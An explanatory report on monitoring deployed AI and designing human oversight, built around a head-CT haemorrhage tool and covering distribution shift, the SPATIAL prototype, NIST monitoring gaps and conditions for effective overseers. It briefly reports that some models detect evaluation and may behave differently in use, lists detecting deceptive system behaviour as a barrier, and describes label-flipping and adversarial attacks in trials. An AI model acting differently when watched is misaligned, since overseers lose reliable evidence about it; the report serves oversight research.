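# Keeping AI systems trustworthy and under human oversight after deployment: the open research problems

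## What continuous trustworthiness analysis and human oversight are

Continuous trustworthiness analysis is the repeated measurement of an AI system's accuracy, robustness, fairness, security and privacy while the system is in use, to detect any decline. Human oversight is the deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can intervene when it goes wrong. Both continue after pre-release testing ends. They depend on each other because overseers need measurements to see beyond individual cases, and measurements lead to changes only if someone can act on them.

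A hospital might use a commercial AI tool to look for haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) on CT scans of the head. The tool gives each scan a probability of haemorrhage and moves the suspicious ones to the top of the queue. A radiologist checks each flag against the images and writes the report. Over months, a clinical safety officer tracks changes in the share of scans the tool flags and the share of flags that radiologists overrule. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) work through a similar case in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Radiology is a sensible example because it accounts for about 76% of all AI-enabled medical devices authorised by the US regulator, the FDA, as of December 2025, according to Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*. They also report that most of the systems in use lack robust performance monitoring.

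Such a tool is useful but far from perfect, so somebody has to catch both the haemorrhages it misses and its false alarms. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* compared one with trainee radiologists on 2,153 emergency scans, taking the senior radiologist's diagnosis as the correct answer. The software found 84.0% of the haemorrhages (its sensitivity) and correctly did not flag 94.4% of the scans without one (its specificity). The trainees' sensitivity was 96.4% and their specificity was 99.6%. Those rates imply that about 330 of the scans showed a haemorrhage, and that the software missed around 50 of them and raised around 100 false alarms.

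### Trust and trustworthiness

*Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) defines trust as the user's belief that a system will behave as expected in a scenario that carries some risk and uncertainty. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, which is trustworthy in a scenario when it satisfies the user's requirements for that scenario. Read strictly, this is a yes-or-no test, which is a poor fit for a tool that misses 16 haemorrhages in 100. But the paper also refers to levels of trustworthiness, and it is more practical to treat trustworthiness as the degree to which a system has the properties that justify relying on it.

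Trust and trustworthiness can change independently. A radiologist who has seen three hundred correct flags in a row trusts the tool more than she did in her first week, though the tool is no better than it was. Liebherr and colleagues call trust calibrated when it matches the system's actual trustworthiness. If the radiologist trusts the tool too much, she skims the unflagged scans, and if she trusts it too little, she checks everything twice and saves no time. In studies that Liebherr and colleagues review, users reacted more strongly to a fall in a system's reliability than to a rise, and false alarms damaged trust more than misses did. This is a problem for the CT tool because a missed haemorrhage can kill, while a false flag wastes a few minutes. Yet the radiologist sees every false flag and may never learn of a miss.

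Trustworthiness depends on more than accuracy. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) lists six requirements: human agency and oversight, fairness and non-discrimination, transparency and explainability, robustness and accuracy, privacy and security, and accountability. A good average can hide poor results for one group of patients, so Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model*, set out to break down a haemorrhage model's performance by demographic group and by the type and location of the bleed. Monitoring methods can have the same weakness. Fang and colleagues built an AI monitor, which checks the outputs of another AI system, and found that the monitor's performance differed across gender, age and racial groups.

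### Why a release test goes out of date

A test result describes one version of a system on one set of cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* pools 51 studies of haemorrhage detection software and reports a sensitivity of 94.5%, about ten points above the 84.0% in the comparison with trainees. Products, patients and reference diagnoses differ between studies, so the gap doesn't prove that performance declined. But a hospital that planned around the pooled figure and got 84.0% would see about three times as many misses as it expected.

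AI tools also change when they are updated. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* evaluated a new version of a haemorrhage detection tool, which its developers had tuned to miss as few bleeds as possible. When the new version marks a scan as clear, it is right 99.2% of the time, but it raises more false flags than the initial version did. That may well be a good tradeoff for a tool that sorts a queue. However, a radiologist who had learned from experience how often the initial version's flags were right has to relearn this for the new one.

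An AI tool can perform worse over time even if the tool itself doesn't change. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, lists changes in equipment, scanning protocols and patient demographics as known causes of drift in the images, which may reduce performance. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) cites studies indicating that over 90% of AI models can degrade with time. That figure doesn't measure how fast or how far they decline, so it is a better reason to check every tool than to be alarmed about any one of them. Vendors cannot do this checking alone, because not all of them monitor how their products perform locally, and the same paper calls the monitoring they do "invariably incomplete".

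Checking the tool is hard because it requires labels, the correct answers for individual cases. The five societies point out that nobody can compute the tool's sensitivity in real time, since the true diagnoses are not yet available. They suggest comparing its output with the radiologist's final report instead. This is a reasonable substitute, but it is unreliable if radiologists develop automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking. Their reports will then agree with the tool even when it is wrong, so its performance will appear to improve when oversight has become worse.

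### Distribution shift and its three kinds

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system receives in use and the data on which its developers trained or tested it. Let X be a head scan and Y the correct answer for it, 1 for haemorrhage and 0 for none. The developers' data follow some joint distribution P(X, Y), and the hospital's data follow another. Since P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y), the two distributions can differ in any of these four factors.

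**The inputs, P(X), change.** The hospital buys a new scanner, or starts scanning many patients who have just had brain surgery. The tool now receives images of a kind that was rare in its training data, but the correct answer for any given image has not changed, so P(Y|X) stays the same. Machine learning researchers call this covariate shift. Gaube and colleagues list motion, metal artefacts and post-operative changes among the conditions in which a head-CT tool may underperform. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* used the emergence of COVID-19 in chest X-rays as a natural experiment.

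**The frequency of the condition changes: P(Y).** Here haemorrhages look as they always did, but there are more or fewer of them (label shift). The tool's sensitivity and specificity can hold steady while the meaning of a flag changes a great deal. Write s for sensitivity, c for specificity and π for the share of scanned patients who have a haemorrhage. By Bayes' rule,

share of flags that are correct = s·π / (s·π + (1 − c)(1 − π)).

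With the 84.0% sensitivity and 94.4% specificity from the comparison with trainees, 89% of flags are correct if the hospital scans mostly trauma patients and 35% of them are bleeding. If the hospital then extends the tool to everyone who comes in with a headache and π drops to 5%, only 44% of flags are correct, even though the software has not changed. Published results show the same effect. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a pooled analysis, reports that only 49.6–60.8% of flags are correct among unselected emergency patients.

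**The relation between input and correct answer, P(Y|X), changes.** Suppose the department decides that a thin trace of blood, which it used to report as insignificant, now counts as a haemorrhage. The same image then has a different correct answer, which is called concept shift. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* lists changes in diagnostic criteria and reporting standards among the causes of drift, along with changes in patients and hardware. This kind of drift is the hardest to notice because the images look the same as before. No statistic computed on them will change, so only new labels can reveal it.

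These types of shift overlap. A change in P(Y) also changes P(Y|X), because an ambiguous grey smear is less likely to be blood when blood is rare. "Concept shift" usually means a change in P(Y|X) beyond this side effect. Several shifts can also happen together, as when a hospital opens a stroke unit and gets new machines, sicker patients and new protocols in the same month. Not every shift is harmful. A better scanner changes P(X) and may well help the tool, so if an alarm reports only that the data have changed, the safety officer still has to work out whether the change is a problem.

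### What human oversight is

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a "deliberate" effort to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a given job. One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and they intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Because oversight must be deliberate, a colleague who happens to notice an odd flag is helpful but does not provide it. The hospital has to assign somebody to look, train them and give them the authority to act.

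Success in human oversight can be defined more or less strictly. The least strict standard requires a person to take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. A stricter one requires the overseer to spot inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. The strictest requires the person and the system together to do better than either would alone, so the overseer must also avoid overriding good outputs.

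Two rates describe how well overseers and monitors detect errors. The hit rate is the share of wrong or harmful outputs they flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs they flag. The CT tool's own sensitivity and specificity measure how well it reads scans, not how well the radiologist checks its outputs. In the 2,153 scans above, the software produced roughly 150 wrong outputs and 2,000 right ones. A radiologist who corrected 120 of the wrong ones and wrongly overruled 20 of the right ones would have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

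Raising one rate tends to raise the other, and whether the change helps overall depends on the cases. Fang and colleagues built a monitor that runs five independent models on the same scan and warns the radiologist when their results disagree with the main tool's. The warnings improved accuracy on scans the tool classified as positive, regardless of how common haemorrhage was. On scans it classified as negative, they helped modestly where haemorrhage was common, but the false alarms often outweighed the gain where it was rare.

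One person reviewing individual outputs cannot see everything, so Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. For head CT, they describe the layers roughly as follows.

| Layer | Overseers | What they watch | How often | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Reporting radiologists | Single outputs, set against the images and the patient's history | Continuously, case by case | Override or ignore the output, seek a second opinion, escalate |
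| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety and quality teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents or updates | Recalibrate or retrain the model, restrict or suspend its use |
| Compliance | Regulators, compliance officers, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, adverse-event reports, departures from approved use | At periodic audits, and after serious incidents | Order retraining, restrict deployment, withdraw certification |

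The layers are roles and not people. The same radiologist may use the tool, oversee it case by case and report a suspicious pattern to the safety officer, which is an escalation from the real-time layer to the systemic one. (The general definition has the compliance layer monitoring in real time too. The head-CT example relies on audits and incident reports, which seems nearer to what a regulator could manage.)

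Each layer of oversight misses something. A radiologist who overrules two odd flags in a week cannot know that forty colleagues did the same. The safety officer sees the total but may lose the clinical detail behind it. She can use a control chart like the one *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested on chest X-ray software. The chart accumulates small deviations, adjusted for patients' age and sex, and signals when a product starts to report more or fewer findings than expected. The signal doesn't show whether the software or the patients have changed, so she has to go back to the radiologists to find out.

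### In the loop, on the loop, and meaningful control

Oversight is commonly described by the person's role, and Kowald and colleagues give the usual terms. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in the system's individual decisions, as when a physician reviews a suggested diagnosis before deciding. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and steps in when necessary, as when an operator supervises an autonomous vehicle remotely. A human in command decides whether, when and how to use the system. With humans out of the loop, the system runs without human intervention.

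These terms fit tasks better than whole systems. The radiologist is in the loop for the diagnosis because she signs the report. But the tool reorders the queue without asking her, so she is at most on the loop for the order of reading, and a scan with a haemorrhage that the tool missed can wait at the bottom for hours. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that when radiologists no longer report a film at all, the hospital also loses the audits that compare their readings with the software's. It suggests having radiologists report a random sample of the films that the AI called normal.

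Being in the loop also doesn't guarantee that a person can change anything. The concept of "meaningful human control" is meant to address this problem. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. By 2014 it had become a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven then tied the concept to a theory of moral responsibility with two conditions: the mechanism that produces an action must respond to reasons for and against that action, and the agent must own the mechanism. The concept still has no universally accepted definition and is not part of international humanitarian law.

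Liu and Xu's more practical version of meaningful control requires that people understand how the system decides, can intervene effectively, and remain accountable for the result. By that standard, a radiologist who has full authority to overrule the tool but only ten seconds per scan to do so is in the loop without meaningful control. So is a radiologist whose corrections the software overwrites.

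### Three problems and four views

Research on the subject focuses on three problems. The first is detecting harmful change when labels are late, costly or missing and much of the change is harmless. The second is overseeing many systems at once. A hospital that used to run one tool may now run a dozen. Oversight is harder still with AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps and act through tools such as a browser or a code terminal. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible when several agents interact. The third problem is keeping people engaged. People are poor at long stretches of passive watching, and relying on AI can erode the expertise that oversight requires. The end result is rubber-stamping, or routine approval without a check that could have led to rejection.

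There are four broad views of what to do. The first, reflected in the EU-funded SPATIAL project and NIST AI 800-4, a report by the US standards institute, is that developers and users should measure trustworthiness continuously and act on what they find. A second view, prominent at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, is that oversight works when organisations design the overseer's job, tools and training for it. Critics such as the legal and policy scholar Ben Green argue that an individual overseer often provides only an illusion of control, and that control must come from institutions and limits on use instead. Finally, some researchers hold that AI monitors must do most of the watching, with people handling the few cases the monitors escalate, because no human workforce can keep up with the volume and speed of AI systems' activity now.

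## The view that AI should be measured continuously in use

Supporters of continuous measurement start from the fact that an overseer can act only on what somebody measures. The head-CT tool illustrates this. Suppose an emergency department sees three haemorrhages a day and the tool's sensitivity falls from 84% to 75%. On most days the tool will still miss one bleed or none, so no radiologist will notice the change from her own cases. Somebody has to add up months of results before the safety officer has grounds to restrict the tool.

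*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) gives several reasons why harder tests before release wouldn't remove the problem. Developers mostly test in controlled environments, which lack the variety of real use. Generative systems such as chatbots can respond differently to the same input on different runs, so a test only samples their behaviour. A deployed model also works alongside servers, tools and filters, which add more ways to fail. Researchers have also found that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use.

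Release tests are still worth running. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring as an extension of testing into live use, and the results of monitoring can improve the next round of tests. Software companies have long tracked whether their live systems are running and how fast they respond. Tracking fairness, robustness or privacy is much harder.

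### How the SPATIAL architecture works

The SPATIAL project built a prototype to try continuous measurement. In *The SPATIAL Architecture* (2024), Ottun, Marasinghe and colleagues argue for measurements along the whole pipeline that produces a model, because a fault or an attack at any step can change the model's behaviour. In this pipeline, developers collect and clean data, label it, train a model, evaluate it and deploy it, then repeat the cycle as new data arrive.

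An "AI sensor", which is software that developers insert into the application's code or run alongside it, takes these measurements. Each sensor measures one property, such as fairness, but one sensor per property may be too few. Flores (2024), in *AI Sensors and Dashboards*, points out that a fairness sensor on the raw data could check whether different groups receive favourable labels at the same rate. A second sensor, after deployment, could check whether people who should get a favourable decision are equally likely to get it in every group.

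The sensor sends its request through a gateway to a separate service, which calculates the metric and returns the result. Each service runs in its own software container, so engineers can replace a metric without rewriting the application, or add computing power only where demand is high. Several of the prototype's services explain a model's outputs. SHAP, for example, estimates how much each input feature contributed to an output, and LIME can rank the regions of an image by their influence. Other services measure accuracy and resilience to attack. Resilience has two parts, "impact" (how much damage an attack does) and "complexity" (how much effort it takes).

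The results go to a dashboard, where an operator looks for problems and feeds corrections back into the pipeline. If she sees signs that somebody has tampered with the training labels, she can have the labels cleaned and the model retrained. Not everyone who sees the dashboard should have this power. Flores gives the example of a bank, where customers could inspect the fairness of a loan model but only designated experts could adjust it.

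Someone must also decide how often the sensors take readings, and Flores regards this as an open question. Checking only after each model update could miss an attack that comes between updates, but more frequent readings use more energy and can slow the application.

### What the trials found

Ottun and colleagues tried the system on two industrial applications. The first was a phone app that detects when an elderly person falls and calls for help. They trained five kinds of model on a public dataset of 11,771 movement recordings from 30 people. They flipped the labels on 1% to 50% of the training data, retrained the models and tested them on clean data. Average performance fell from 90% to 75% as the share of flipped labels rose. One model, a random forest, started at 97% accuracy and still scored 93% with 30% of its labels flipped, but became unusable at 40%. An operator watching only its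 accuracy would have had little warning that it was about to fail.

A measure based on SHAP might give earlier warning. For each fall in the test data, Ottun and colleagues found the five most similar recordings and measured how much the explanations of the model's outputs differed between them. Similar movements should have similar explanations, but the differences grew as the researchers flipped more labels. They computed this for only one of the five models and used a clean test set in which they already knew which movements were falls. A hospital or phone company may not have such a test set that matches its current users.

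The second application classifies internet traffic as web browsing, interactive use or video. The researchers altered the inputs slightly to mislead the models. Accuracy fell from 96% to 71% for a neural network, from 94% to 72% for LightGBM, and from 94% to 54% for XGBoost. All three results are below the roughly 80% that a program would score by always answering "web", since 304 of the 382 traffic records in the dataset were web browsing.

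The sensors responded to this attack, but they gave limited information. SHAP showed that the model had changed which network features it relied on most. The researchers concede that this didn't identify the cause or show how far performance had fallen, so they added the two resilience measures. Impact was 29%, 28% and 45% for the three models, almost exactly the share of answers they now got wrong. Complexity was 37.86 microseconds for all three, because the researchers had generated the attack using only the neural network. An operator would have learned little from either measure beyond what the accuracy figures already showed.

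Ottun and colleagues also tested speed. With 100 simultaneous requests on tabular data, SHAP and LIME averaged 229 and 243 milliseconds, and the impact measure took about 1.6 seconds. Images took much longer. With 5 to 25 simultaneous requests, LIME's response time did not stay below a second, and the delay grew with each additional user. The prototype needed six machines, and the explanation methods were demanding enough to require dedicated ones. Each added metric is another service to run, secure and update. They conclude that the analysis gives useful insights but is so slow and resource-intensive that it is "unsuitable for critical applications".

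This result is awkward because oversight matters most in critical applications. It is more of a problem for checking each case as it arrives than for the slower layers of oversight, because a safety officer who reviews a tool monthly can let the computation run overnight. The larger gap in the evidence is that these trials didn't follow a live system through months of ordinary change, or test whether an operator at the dashboard would have responded correctly. They only simulated attacks on a benchmark and a testbed.

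### The SPATIAL roadmap

Ottun and colleagues say four challenges remain open. One is to package every trustworthiness property as a sensor that developers can easily add to ordinary software, and to combine the readings into a score that people can compare. Fairness in a loan decision and explainability in object detection require different measurements, but earlier trust scores treated all properties alike.

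Human oversight is another challenge. Tuning a model takes repeated rounds of human feedback, which developers need a way to build into the pipeline. A dashboard also has to explain its readings in terms its audience knows, and these differ between software developers and ordinary users. The researchers suggest that a language model could do the translating. Somebody must then decide which changes an individual may make, such as removing her data from the training set or choosing a different algorithm, when other people depend on the same model. Finally, dashboards need to motivate people to take part in the tuning, and whether people use what dashboards show is a separate question.

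The third challenge is attacks. There are many kinds, so operators need several detection methods, an estimate of how well the system can withstand each attack, and suggested countermeasures. They need these quickly, but some checks require replaying the entire training process.

The last problem is privacy. Developers can obscure personal data before training on it, but this tends to make the model worse. The sensors also need direct access to the model and its data, which gives attackers another way in. Secure hardware could help, as could encryption methods that allow computation on encrypted data. Both require extra computation, and secure hardware also limits which programming languages and storage developers can use.

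### What practitioners say is missing

Rao and colleagues at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation consulted more widely than a single research team, whose roadmap may reflect the peculiarities of its own prototype. In April and May 2025 they held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and they reviewed 87 papers. They sorted their findings into six categories of monitoring and distinguished "gaps", which are areas that have received too little attention, from "barriers", which are known obstacles.

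| Category | Question | Main gaps and barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Gaps: comparing models systematically; setting baselines and thresholds. Barriers: detecting drift and decline; missing correct answers; the burden of long-term tracking |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Gap: costs beyond computing. Barrier: logs scattered across many machines |
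| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Gaps: feedback loops between people and AI; who the users are, what they intend and how they behave; usage data that nobody analyses. Barrier: the burden of collecting feedback |
| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Barrier: detecting deceptive behaviour by the system |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and other rules? | Gap: tracking breaches of terms of service. Barrier: complex and changing policy |
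| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Gaps: metrics for benefits to people; incident logs that miss widespread harms. Barrier: following models that anyone can download and modify |

Some problems affect all six categories. There are no trusted standards for monitoring methods, and which methods work depends heavily on how the AI is used. Results are uncertain, and monitoring can threaten privacy and security. Hospitals and other deployers often can't inspect the models they buy, and developers often don't know how customers use them. Neither side has an established way to share information about incidents, and companies under competitive pressure have little reason to publish their failures. Monitoring also takes money, expertise and administrative work, and human reviewers struggle to keep up with rapid rollouts.

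Human factors produced the widest range of problems and made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that monitoring human factors may be underexplored. This matters for oversight because a dashboard that tracks only the model would not show that a radiologist has started to accept every flag.

Many of the open questions are basic, and even people who work on monitoring don't agree on who should do it. Participants asked who should monitor a system, who should fix what monitoring finds, and how to spare end users the work. They asked whether existing metrics are enough, whether the effort should depend on the level of risk, and when an AI feature is minor enough to leave alone. They also asked how often to check ("Does continuous really mean continuous?"), how monitoring relates to auditing, which release tests can be reused after deployment,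 and how to balance automated checks with human ones. Because these comments came from invited experts, they can't show how common each problem is.

They can get limited help from the research literature. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 136 studies of machine-learning monitoring, made up of 100 formal publications and 36 pieces of grey literature such as preprints, company blogs and tool documentation. Only 13.2% of the studies included an evaluation in industry. Another 52.9% relied on laboratory experiments and similar academic tests, and 23.5% offered a proposal with at most a small example. Nearly 70% of the grey sources mentioned no limitations of their methods. The review left out large language models, so its findings apply to more traditional systems like the CT tool.

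Practitioners tend to choose what to monitor based on past incidents, intuition or trial and error, which leaves blind spots. Naveed and colleagues recommend standard ways to specify what a monitor should measure, when it should raise an alarm and what should happen next. They also call for realistic datasets for testing monitors, more automation, consolidated guidelines and closer work with industry. They recommend that monitors take account of their setting, since a change in policy or season can explain an alarm that the data alone can't. Finally, they recommend better tools for neglected properties such as privacy, and the use of language models to help diagnose problems.

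### Assurance cases that stay current

Some framework must connect measurements to a decision, and an assurance case could do this. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers already write them for safety-critical systems, such as those in aircraft and cars. An assurance case divides a main claim into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with a test result, an analysis or a record. It also states its assumptions.

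The main claim for the CT tool might be that it is safe for sorting the queue of adult emergency head scans. Three supporting statements could be that staff use it only on adult scans from approved scanners, that at least 10% of those patients have a haemorrhage, and that the tool detects at least 80% of haemorrhages. Normally the hospital would gather evidence for these statements before launch and file the document. To keep the case current, it would link each statement to a live measurement, a limit, and an action if the measurement crosses that limit.

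Some of the three statements would take longer to check than others. Software could check the patient's age and the scanner model for every scan and block those that don't qualify. The hospital could estimate the frequency of haemorrhage from some weeks of radiologists' reports. If it fell from 10% to 5%, the share of correct flags would drop from about 63% to 44%, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity, and the hospital would have to revisit its argument. Sensitivity would take the longest to check. The hospital sees three haemorrhages a day, or about 90 a month. Even with a reliable independent diagnosis for every patient, a monthly estimate near 84% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. A year's data would reduce this to about 2 points. A monthly figure of 78% would therefore be weak evidence of decline, and the safety officer would have to decide whether to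 wait for more data. Statistical tests for shift are meant to give an earlier signal.

Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir (2024), in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems*, propose a compatible approach. From automated driving they borrow the "operational design domain", a description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. They want developers to apply it throughout the system's life and connect it with restrictions on use, evaluation metrics and the assurance argument. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, point to wider discussion of "dynamic assurance" for systems whose behaviour nobody can fully characterise at deployment. They also note that yes-or-no safety claims suit AI poorly when its outputs vary by chance, which is a reason to write claims as rates with limits.

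A live assurance case would flag only the kinds of problems its writers anticipated. If nobody wrote a claim about patients who have recently had brain surgery, every indicator could stay green while the tool failed on those patients. The hospital would still need incident reports and radiologists' complaints to find the missing claims.

### Properties that trade off

One objection to continuous measurement is that trustworthiness is not a single quantity. Improving one property can damage another, and Flores lists conflicts between robustness and privacy, accuracy and fairness, and transparency and security. An overall score would hide these conflicts. Suppose an update to a medical tool lowers its accuracy score from 0.95 to 0.80 and raises its fairness score from 0.60 to 0.75. The average stays at 0.775, so the dashboard would show no change even though patients would be getting a very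 different tool.

A single combined score would also be vulnerable to two problems that participants in the NIST workshops raised. One is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being informative once people are under pressure to improve it. The other is the "streetlight effect", where people study whatever has data readily available. A team aiming to raise the score could do so by working on whichever property is easiest to measure.

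Supporters of measurement can reply that they don't need a single score. A hospital could set a separate minimum for each property and treat any breach as a reason to investigate. In a related field, Bosch and colleagues first ranked organisations' use of AI in software engineering on one five-level scale. After interviewing eighteen senior practitioners, they replaced it with eight separate dimensions, on which a higher level is not necessarily better.

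This reply seems right, and it makes the objection a reason to measure more. Trade-offs exist whether or not anyone tracks them, and separate measurements at least make them visible. But measurements can't determine where the minimums should be. Whether to accept more missed haemorrhages among older patients in return for fewer overall is a question of values that someone accountable has to answer. One part of the SPATIAL vision therefore looks premature for high-stakes uses. Flores imagines sensors that automatically balance properties against one another, which could hide the most important decision in software unless people first set firm limits on the trade-offs.

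### Legal requirements and technical metrics

The other objection is that a system can satisfy its metrics without satisfying the law. Stettinger and colleagues list seven requirements for high-risk systems under the draft of the EU's AI Act. Six of them, including human oversight, fairness and accountability, closely resemble those in Kowald and colleagues' list. The seventh concerns the well-being of society and the environment. Few of these can be expressed as a number. SPATIAL's prototype uses SHAP to support accountability, because SHAP helps explain what led to a decision. But a patient can't use a ranking of input features to find out who is responsible for a missed haemorrhage or how to complain about it.

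Even where metrics exist, a general legal duty not to discriminate may not determine which one to use. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to detect haemorrhages on scans, and haemorrhage is more common among the men it scans than among the women. If the tool detects the same share of haemorrhages in both groups, it will usually flag a larger share of men. If the hospital adjusts it to flag both groups equally often, it will probably miss more haemorrhages in men or raise more false alarms for women. Both approaches can be defended as fair.

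Ottun and colleagues accept that legal and technical ideas of trustworthiness don't match. They chose their metrics on technical grounds and left the legal analysis to others. To deal with the mismatch, they separate sensors from services, which lets developers swap in a better metric when lawyers and regulators agree on one. This solves the engineering problem but helps only if a better metric exists. Just three of the 136 studies that Naveed and colleagues reviewed aimed to ensure privacy. In the workshop discussions that Rao and colleagues report, participants also had more trouble with what to monitor for compliance than with how to monitor it.

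A better reply is to treat the metrics as evidence for a legal judgement, not a substitute for it. An assurance case works well here because its main claim can use the law's terms while the supporting claims are measurable. The hospital would have to explain in writing why an equal detection rate for men and women is the right test of non-discrimination in this setting, and a regulator or a patient's lawyer could dispute that reasoning. For accountability, the evidence would mostly be documents, such as a policy naming the person with authority to suspend the tool and records of what that person did when the measurements crossed a limit.

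## The view that oversight works when the human job is designed for it

A dashboard can show that a haemorrhage tool has fallen below its limit, but somebody still has to notice the reading, understand it and act on it. People often fail at this. Supporters of designing the job around the overseer think they fail for ordinary, well-known reasons, such as a lack of information, authority, time or motivation. An employer can change all four. A hospital can show the radiologist where the tool suspects a bleed, let her overrule it without asking anyone, give her fewer scans per hour and stop rewarding speed alone. On this view, a radiologist who approves every flag after ten seconds has a badly designed job, and her record is weak evidence of how she would do in a better one.

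Air traffic control is probably the best example to support this view. As Gaube and colleagues describe it, controllers learn the limits of the software that predicts flight paths and collisions. They can override any recommendation in their own sector and switch off a tool that malfunctions. Supervisors watch the controllers' workload and split up busy sectors. Software changes often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before anyone uses them. If the main systems fail, many organisations have a basic backup that does just enough for every aircraft to land. This description covers how the work is organised, not how many software errors controllers catch. Aviation is also one of the most heavily regulated industries, so most employers would have to do much more to match these arrangements.

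### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that a person overseeing an AI system is effective at reducing its risks if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. It doesn't always require a stop button. For a tool that assesses university applications, the overseer may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider. The radiologist has causal power over her report, but not over the queue if she can't move a scan up. Sterz and colleagues also warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the person influence. A button for reporting bad flags would be one if nobody read the reports.

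Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which actions are available and what they would lead to. The radiologist can see the images and the patient's history, so she can often judge a flag for herself. She would still lack epistemic access if nobody had told her that the vendor updated the tool last week, or that it does badly on patients who have just had brain surgery.

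An overseer has self-control if she can choose any available action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep or the job itself can take this away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person can't help letting her mind wander. A radiologist near the end of a night shift, after dozens of normal scans, may have a similar problem.

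Finally, an overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions could meet the other three conditions and still do harm on purpose. An overseer can also fail this condition because of a conflict of interest. A hiring manager may have to prevent unfairness while also inviting only the candidates who look best, and a radiologist's bonus may depend on how many scans she reads.

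Oversight can fail when just one of the four conditions is missing. Suppose the tool marks a scan as clear despite a thin bleed along the inside of the skull. An alert, conscientious radiologist with full authority to overrule the tool will still miss the bleed if her screen shows the image too coarsely. A better screen won't help if she has been awake for twenty hours. Sleep won't help if she has stopped disagreeing with the tool because her department counts every disagreement against her. As a rough illustration, if each condition held for 90% of the tool's errors, independently of the others, all four would hold for only about 66% of them. A remedy for one condition can therefore work as intended and still prevent little harm.

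The first three conditions are also what Sterz and colleagues require for moral responsibility. So if a hospital names a radiologist as the overseer but withholds the information she needs to spot an error, she isn't morally responsible for failing to prevent it. (They caution that legal responsibility can differ.)

This account is hard to test. Its conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each is enough, because that depends on the setting. This is sensible, but whenever oversight fails, a supporter can conclude afterwards that some condition must have been missing. To test the account, a hospital would have to set thresholds in advance, such as a minimum reading time per scan, and then check whether overseers who meet them catch the errors.

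Sterz and colleagues also list sixteen factors that may help or hinder an overseer, five in the system's design, six in the person and five in the surroundings. For example, time pressure can reduce both causal power and epistemic access, while good training can improve all four conditions. Accountability could help or hinder. An overseer who has to justify her decisions may take more care, but if she has to file a report every time she overrules the tool, she may stop overruling it. The list draws on earlier research and is meant to prompt ideas, so a hospital can't use it to determine which change would help most.

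### From conditions to a job description

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person collects cues until the evidence is strong enough to justify stepping in. Monitoring can fail at three points, and intervention at two more. The table gives an invented example of each failure from head CT.

| Precondition | Question | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability | Does the overseer have the right information? | The tool's confidence score appears only after she has signed the report |
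| Information detection | Can she pick out what matters? | The important warning is one of forty alerts on her screen |
| Information interpretation | Does she read it correctly? | She takes a rise in flags for a busy week, when a new scanner is confusing the tool |
| Oversight capability | Is she able to act? | She thinks the tool is unsafe but doesn't know who may suspend it |
| Intervention feasibility | Is the action practical now? | Suspending the tool tonight would delay urgent scans |

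A capable overseer needs formal authority, the skill and willingness to act, a correct understanding of the situation and good coordination with other overseers. Feasibility depends on how much effort an intervention takes, how often she has to intervene, what it costs and whether it could itself cause harm.

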